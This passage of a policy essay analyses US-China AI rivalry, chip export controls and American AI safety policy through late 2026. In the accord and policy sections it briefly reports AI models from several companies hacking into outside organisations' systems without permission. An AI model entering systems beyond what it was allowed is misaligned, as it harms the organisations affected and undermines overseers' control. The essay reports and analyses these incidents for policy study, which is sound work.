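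| November 2026 | Restricted overseas data centres | Prevention, hastened by scandal | They exempted American companies, and acted just before a summit |

Prevention explains the Biden years well and the Trump years poorly. Biden officials set the strictest goal in 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek's R1 convinced many Americans that China was close behind. After R1, the Trump administration approved increasingly powerful chips for export. If a shrinking lead made governments stricter, controls should have tightened after R1, so the change of president explains the timing much better.

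Good evidence also supports the bargaining explanation. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, which American factories need. When Trump and Xi met a month later, each side agreed to suspend its new controls for a year. The November 2026 rule could be another attempt to bargain, because Trump has announced or threatened technology restrictions before earlier meetings with Chinese leaders. If he later relaxed the rule in exchange for a concession, the bargaining explanation would be much stronger.

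However, the Trump administration kept refusing to sell China Blackwell chips. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would allow their sale only in two or three years, when Nvidia would "have something else". ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) notes that this could be after he leaves office. Selling them on that schedule would amount to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. Biden's administration wanted the largest lead in chips it could get, while Trump's seemed content to stay a generation or two ahead and earn money by selling China older chips.

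The quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick also makes it misleading to treat the United States as a single worried leader, because what the country did depended on which department was in favour at the time. In November 2026 Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted tougher controls than Lutnick, who was in charge of them, and much of Congress wanted tougher controls still. In April a House committee had approved new restrictions while the administration held back, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026).

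### How much time the controls buy

People who worry about AI accidents support chip controls for a different reason. If controls slow China down, the United States can use the extra time to work on safety and still finish first. Aschenbrenner calls a healthy lead a buffer, and thinks a lead of two years rather than two months could decide whether developers have time to solve alignment problems when progress is fastest. Amodei makes the same case for denying China chips.

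The argument holds only if controls lengthen the lead, and there is good evidence that they limit Chinese computing power, which is only about a seventh of the American total. The requests for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more than they could get, though sellers may have inflated their requests because they expected officials to cut them. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

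The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was closer to the best American models in July 2026 than DeepSeek's R1 had been in January 2025, even though controls had been in force for almost four years.

Supporters of controls have several replies. The gap might have closed completely if China had been able to buy every chip it wanted. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its success partly reflects a weakness in the early rules. Distillation may also have hidden the effects of the chip shortage by letting Chinese companies learn from American models. And if AI progress has sped up, a three-month gap in 2026 is a larger difference in ability than it would have been in 2025.

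If Chinese computing capacity doubled every nine months, as the amount added worldwide does, China would need roughly 25 months to grow from a seventh of the present American level to match it. Yet careful analysts estimate that its best models are only two to eight months behind, so a delay in computing power seems to cause a much shorter delay in models. If the same proportion held for further cuts, halving China's computing power would set it back nine months in computing but add only about one to three months to the American lead in models.

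That is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. Controls could become more effective if AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, because the number of AI researchers a country could run would then depend on how many chips it had. The calculation also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If they rent many, China has more computing power than the official figures suggest, and the November rule could set it back more than earlier rules did. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expects the rule to have a much bigger impact on China than blacklisting one company would.

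### Whether controls provoke

Huang has argued for years that the controls help China's own chip industry. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and called the controls a failure. But a ban on Nvidia's best chips would reduce its share even if Chinese chips had not improved.

Chinese production was still small then. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Commerce Department later approved more than four times as many American chips in six months. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast says that China cannot make advanced chips without foreign machines and probably won't be able to for years. He was promoting a bill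 to restrict those machines, so he had a reason to stress how much China needs them. His argument implies that controls on machines matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips.

The H200 sales offer a partial test of whether American refusals were the main reason for China's drive for self-reliance. If they were, permission to buy should have weakened that drive, but Beijing restricted imports of the chips that Washington had approved. One possible explanation is that the earlier controls had already convinced Chinese leaders that they could not depend on American suppliers, and a permission that Trump could withdraw at any time did not reassure them. But China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, so its leaders probably wanted independence anyway. The controls may still have sped up their efforts.

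A second objection is that controls deepen enmity. The day after Washington tightened its controls in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. China's rare-earth controls of 2025 did more damage, and Washington made concessions in response. This retaliation shows that Beijing is willing to punish the United States for its controls, but not that Chinese leaders now think an American victory in AI would be worse for them than they thought in 2022, which is what deeper enmity would mean in the race models.

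If controls raise enmity, they could undo their own benefit. The table is based on the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a decisiveness of 4 and the same enmity for both states, assuming that controls widen the American lead from 0.25 to 0.50.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, before controls | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.50, enmity unchanged | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
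| 0.50, enmity a little higher | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.50, full enmity | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If enmity stays at 0.7, the wider lead nearly halves the risk. A rise to 0.8 cancels the improvement, and a rise to 1 makes the race much more dangerous than it was without controls. Nobody has measured enmity well enough to tell these cases apart, so anyone who defends controls as a safety policy has to argue that the controls do not make the rivalry much more bitter.

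Sullivan thinks diplomacy can prevent that. He said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition", and that this kept the competition from turning into conflict. The two countries did avoid a military clash while the controls tightened, which gives his view some support, but that period lasted only two years and the most powerful AI systems had not yet been built.

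The formal models also suggest that a laggard may cut corners if it falls further behind. There is little direct evidence that chip controls have had this effect in China. Kimi K3's weak safeguards against hacking are consistent with it, but they could also mean that the company cared little about safeguards to begin with. A better test would measure how Chinese developers' safety work changed after they lost access to chips, and compare that with the change over the same period at companies that had large stockpiles.

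### Whether anyone spent the time on safety

Even if controls lengthen the lead, they make AI safer only if somebody uses the extra months for testing or alignment work. There is little public evidence that officials planned to use the time this way. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan justified the largest possible lead on military and economic grounds and did not mention slowing American development. The January 2026 rule requires independent tests, but only to confirm how powerful the exported chips are. Within the diffusion rule, the control on model weights came closest to a safeguard on AI systems themselves, and the administration repealed it in November 2026.

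A single company also cannot easily use a national lead to slow down. If it took three extra months for testing, it might stay ahead of China but lose customers to its American competitors. To prevent that, Washington would have to make all American companies wait, which export controls do not do.

Better evidence would come from company records. The buffer argument would have a real example if internal documents showed that American developers tested new models for longer after October 2022, or after the controls tightened a year later, because of their lead over China. Longer tests alone would not be enough, because more capable models take longer to test anyway.

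Safety margins are especially hard to infer from chip controls because the Biden and Trump administrations both restricted chip sales to China but took opposite approaches to safety information at home. In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened the chip rules and issued an order on sharing the safety test results of American models. Trump revoked that order, and three months later he stopped sales of the H20 chip to China.

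## American safety policy and talks with China

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the main federal safety requirement for American AI developers was to share test results under President Biden's executive order (Defense One, 2024). The order did not require them to pass a test or delay a release. The Trump administration ended the requirement, pressured states with their own AI laws and told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In 2026 it brought back some government testing, but only for companies that volunteered.

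Officials mentioned the race with China or other rivals at nearly every step. They had other reasons too, including dislike of "woke" AI, lobbying by technology companies, public alarm and growing danger from the models.

### Repealing Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required officials to find all measures taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", and to suspend, revise or cancel them where the law allowed. It also gave them 180 days to write an AI plan.

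The DeepSeek shock cannot have caused either order, because both came before the crash in Nvidia's shares that McKenna reported on 27 January (*Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, 2025). Trump called DeepSeek's model a "wake-up call" for American industry only after the crash, according to InvestmentNews (*Nvidia stock slumps 17% amid DeepSeek shock, but rival shows cracks*, 2025).

Trump had promised more than a year earlier to cancel Biden's order, in a December 2023 speech in Iowa where he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). In their July 2024 platform, Republicans complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" (Fortune, 2024). Trump likewise called for AI free of "engineered social agendas" in his replacement order.

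Ideology and a campaign promise therefore explain the repeal better than perceived decline does. A general wish to stay ahead of China probably contributed, but a president who thought the American lead was secure could have signed the same repeal.

### The Action Plan and the states

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, six months after the DeepSeek shock, so fear of a shrinking lead could have influenced the plan. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the plan's focus as American supremacy in the race with China. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (U.S. federal government, 2025) told agencies to remove regulations that slowed AI and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund that state. It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case they burdened AI companies.

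However, the plan also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood. It recommended research on interpretability, which means working out how a model produces its answers, research on ways to keep AI under control, and more government testing of models. The reason was partly military, since the armed forces cannot easily use a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Rivalry can therefore give a government a reason to pay for safety research. But the plan did not require companies to run any test or delay any release, so it did not increase the safety margin they had to keep.

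Trump's allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Members of both parties and some governors opposed their attempts in Congress, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress by issuing another order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American companies need to be free from cumbersome regulation to win. He set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the Commerce Department considered onerous.

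The order singles out only one law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it says might force models to give false answers. This complaint is more about ideology than speed, and has little to do with testing for dangerous capabilities. The order also could not repeal state laws by itself. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and New York's governor signed a similar law later in December 2025. Safety requirements therefore grew in some states while the federal government was trying to reduce them.

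### Speed in the armed forces

The Pentagon was more open about accepting risk. In a January 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration now calls the Department of War, told its leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use of AI, and created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. The memo also required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

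Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. An eight-week safety test would not fit into that time unless the military could start it before the release.

This is unusually direct evidence that a senior official chose speed over alignment because of a race, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a shrinking lead. Hegseth wrote that the armed forces must "build on" their lead, and expected the race to last for the foreseeable future, so he might have given the same instructions if the lead had been growing. The unclassified text does not mention China. It also governs how quickly the armed forces use models that companies have already released, not how the companies test them.

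### The order Trump refused to sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then head of the central bank, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street executives about it. The administration then drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before release, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

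Officials were also worried about China at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese organisations of stealing frontier AI on an industrial scale.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a revised version without a ceremony. The revision cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30.

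The lobbying firm BGR says in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. It adds that Trump reportedly rejected the draft after David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, raised concerns. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to work for Vice President Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise much the same.

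The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Companies may refuse to take part, and the order rules out using its review process to create a compulsory licence for new models.

No other federal decision links concern for the lead so closely to a smaller safety margin. A 90-day review that delayed American progress by the full 90 days would have used up a third to a half of the lead that Sacks estimated that June, compared with a ninth to a sixth for a 30-day review. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a company can train its next model while the government examines the last one.

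But Trump was defending a lead he described as secure, and technology companies wanted a shorter review for reasons of their own. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls even the weaker order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The danger from Mythos seems to explain why Trump agreed to any review, while lobbying and concern for the lead explain why it was short.

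### The call to pace the frontier

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Over the previous few months he had become convinced that spending more on safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

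Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Amodei behaved like a leader who looks for a deal while still ahead. But his stated reason was growing danger, and he cited China's progress mainly as an obstacle to slowing down. A joint slowdown could also protect his company's position against rivals that had not yet caught up.

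The others gave up little by agreeing, since none promised to slow down alone. On 29 September OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman postponed selling shares to the public until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors.

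Altman may not have meant what he said about slowing down. He may also have meant it but been unwilling to stop first, which would be the same commitment problem between companies. Players running AI companies in the war game Intelligence Rising behaved similarly.

### The September agreements

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and that both governments confirmed this. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

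Such a channel could make war less likely. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing retaliated. But the channel would not make the agents themselves safer. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also set a limit on the talks, writing that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

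American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024, before Amodei's appeal. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026) says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that they excluded AI and advanced chips from their new trade board.

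By September, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Growing danger therefore explains the timing of the agreement better than a change in the American lead does.

Three days after the summit ended, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should have:

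1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, both in training and in use. They cover biological, chemical and hacking risks, including unintended hacking by the model itself.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

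Trump called the accord "morally binding". It set no legal requirements or penalties, though it left open turning the measures into law later. It also set no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. A company could have all four layers in place and still shorten its tests when a rival was about to release a model. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

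The accord's wording on hacking suggests that real accidents influenced it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Public opinion also mattered, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the signing about the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Concern about the race may help explain why the promises were voluntary, but Trump disliked regulation anyway and the companies had an interest in policing themselves.

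### From rejection to guardrails

Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety soon after agreeing to the dialogue, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In early November he sounded more open to safety rules at home. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

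Taken literally, this was a large change. In May Trump had refused to do anything that might get in the way of the American lead, whereas a country that is ahead could give up its whole lead without falling far behind. But Trump may not have chosen his words that carefully. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

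That day Trump met Xi again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that competition over AI would not affect this agreement. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

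The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But inspectors could not easily tell whether an officer had considered an AI system's advice before approving it. Hegseth's January memo called for AI agents to help with battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The armed forces could involve a human in each decision and still give that person very little time to think.

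The November chip rule took effect the same day, so the administration was bargaining with China while also trying to hold it back. It left American companies free to move as fast as they liked.

### Bills in Congress and exceptions in company rules

Some members of Congress want stronger federal oversight of frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three main proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones.

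- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would give the government these powers without setting binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

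The last of these comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months, at least twice as long as most estimates of the American lead. A lawmaker who wanted to use the present lead to improve safety would need faster measures or an agreement with China.

Until a federal law passes, companies mostly set their own safety margins, and some have reserved the right to lower them in response to a rival. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed weaker safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI had to conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar exception, but using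 it would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

These clauses rest on the idea that one company's caution achieves little once another has released something equally dangerous. They apply to Chinese and American rivals alike, and a company could use them even while well ahead. Companies often rewrite such policies, so the clauses are better evidence of how companies reasoned at the time than of what they would do in late 2026.

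### How China has behaved

China is behind the United States in frontier models, but its national government has required more of companies before release than the American government has. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to check for, most of which concern what a model writes, such as political criticism, discrimination or false information. A voluntary framework that Chinese officials updated in September 2025 also covers the risk of people losing control of AI.

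These rules probably have more to do with the Communist Party's wish to control information than with China's position in the AI race. They still show that a government trying to catch up can delay releases if it cares enough about what the delay protects.

In diplomacy, China has favoured international rules more than the United States has. In July 2025, days after Trump's Action Plan, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. After the May 2026 summit, an article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States promising. But Sullivan found Chinese officials sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. A country that is behind also has a reason to favour global rules, since they may restrain the leader more.

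Chinese companies' conduct is less reassuring. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Yet Moonshot released Kimi K3 with weak safeguards against hacking, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove many of its safeguards. Being behind may not be the reason for this, since open weights attract users and Moonshot might release its models the same way if it were ahead.

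### Why the record cannot isolate fear

Several things changed before each American decision, as the table shows.

| Date | Change in federal policy | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ended the duty to share test results | A new president had taken office after promising to end it |
| December 2025 | Put pressure on state AI laws | Congress had failed to block the laws |
| January 2026 | Told the armed forces to remove obstacles, including tests | Commercial models were improving quickly |
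| June 2026 | Began a voluntary review of up to 30 days | Mythos had alarmed officials, and companies had opposed a longer review |
| September 2026 | Obtained voluntary controls and audits | Models had hacked outside systems, and company leaders had called for a slowdown |

By Raschka's measure, the American lead in models was about a month shorter in July 2026 than in January 2025. Over roughly the same period, the Trump administration went from abolishing safety reporting to asking for reviews and audits. The models also became much more dangerous during those 18 months, which is a simpler explanation for the government's added caution than the shrinking lead.

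Both changes can have the same cause. Better methods for building AI make the leader's models more powerful and also spread to its rival, so a government may become more afraid of its own technology and of China at the same time. Five decisions are too few to separate the effects of these two fears from each other or from the effects of ideology and lobbying. Nobody can observe what Trump would have done in the same months with a secure lead, and no other country is in the same position as the United States.

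The 12 days between the cancelled signing in May 2026 and the final order come closest to a fair comparison, because the president, the models and the American lead stayed nearly the same. White House papers from then could show who asked to cut the review from 90 days to 30. Fear of losing the lead would be the better explanation if officials cited new intelligence about Chinese models before any company complained, while lobbying would be the better one if companies complained first and officials added China to the argument later.
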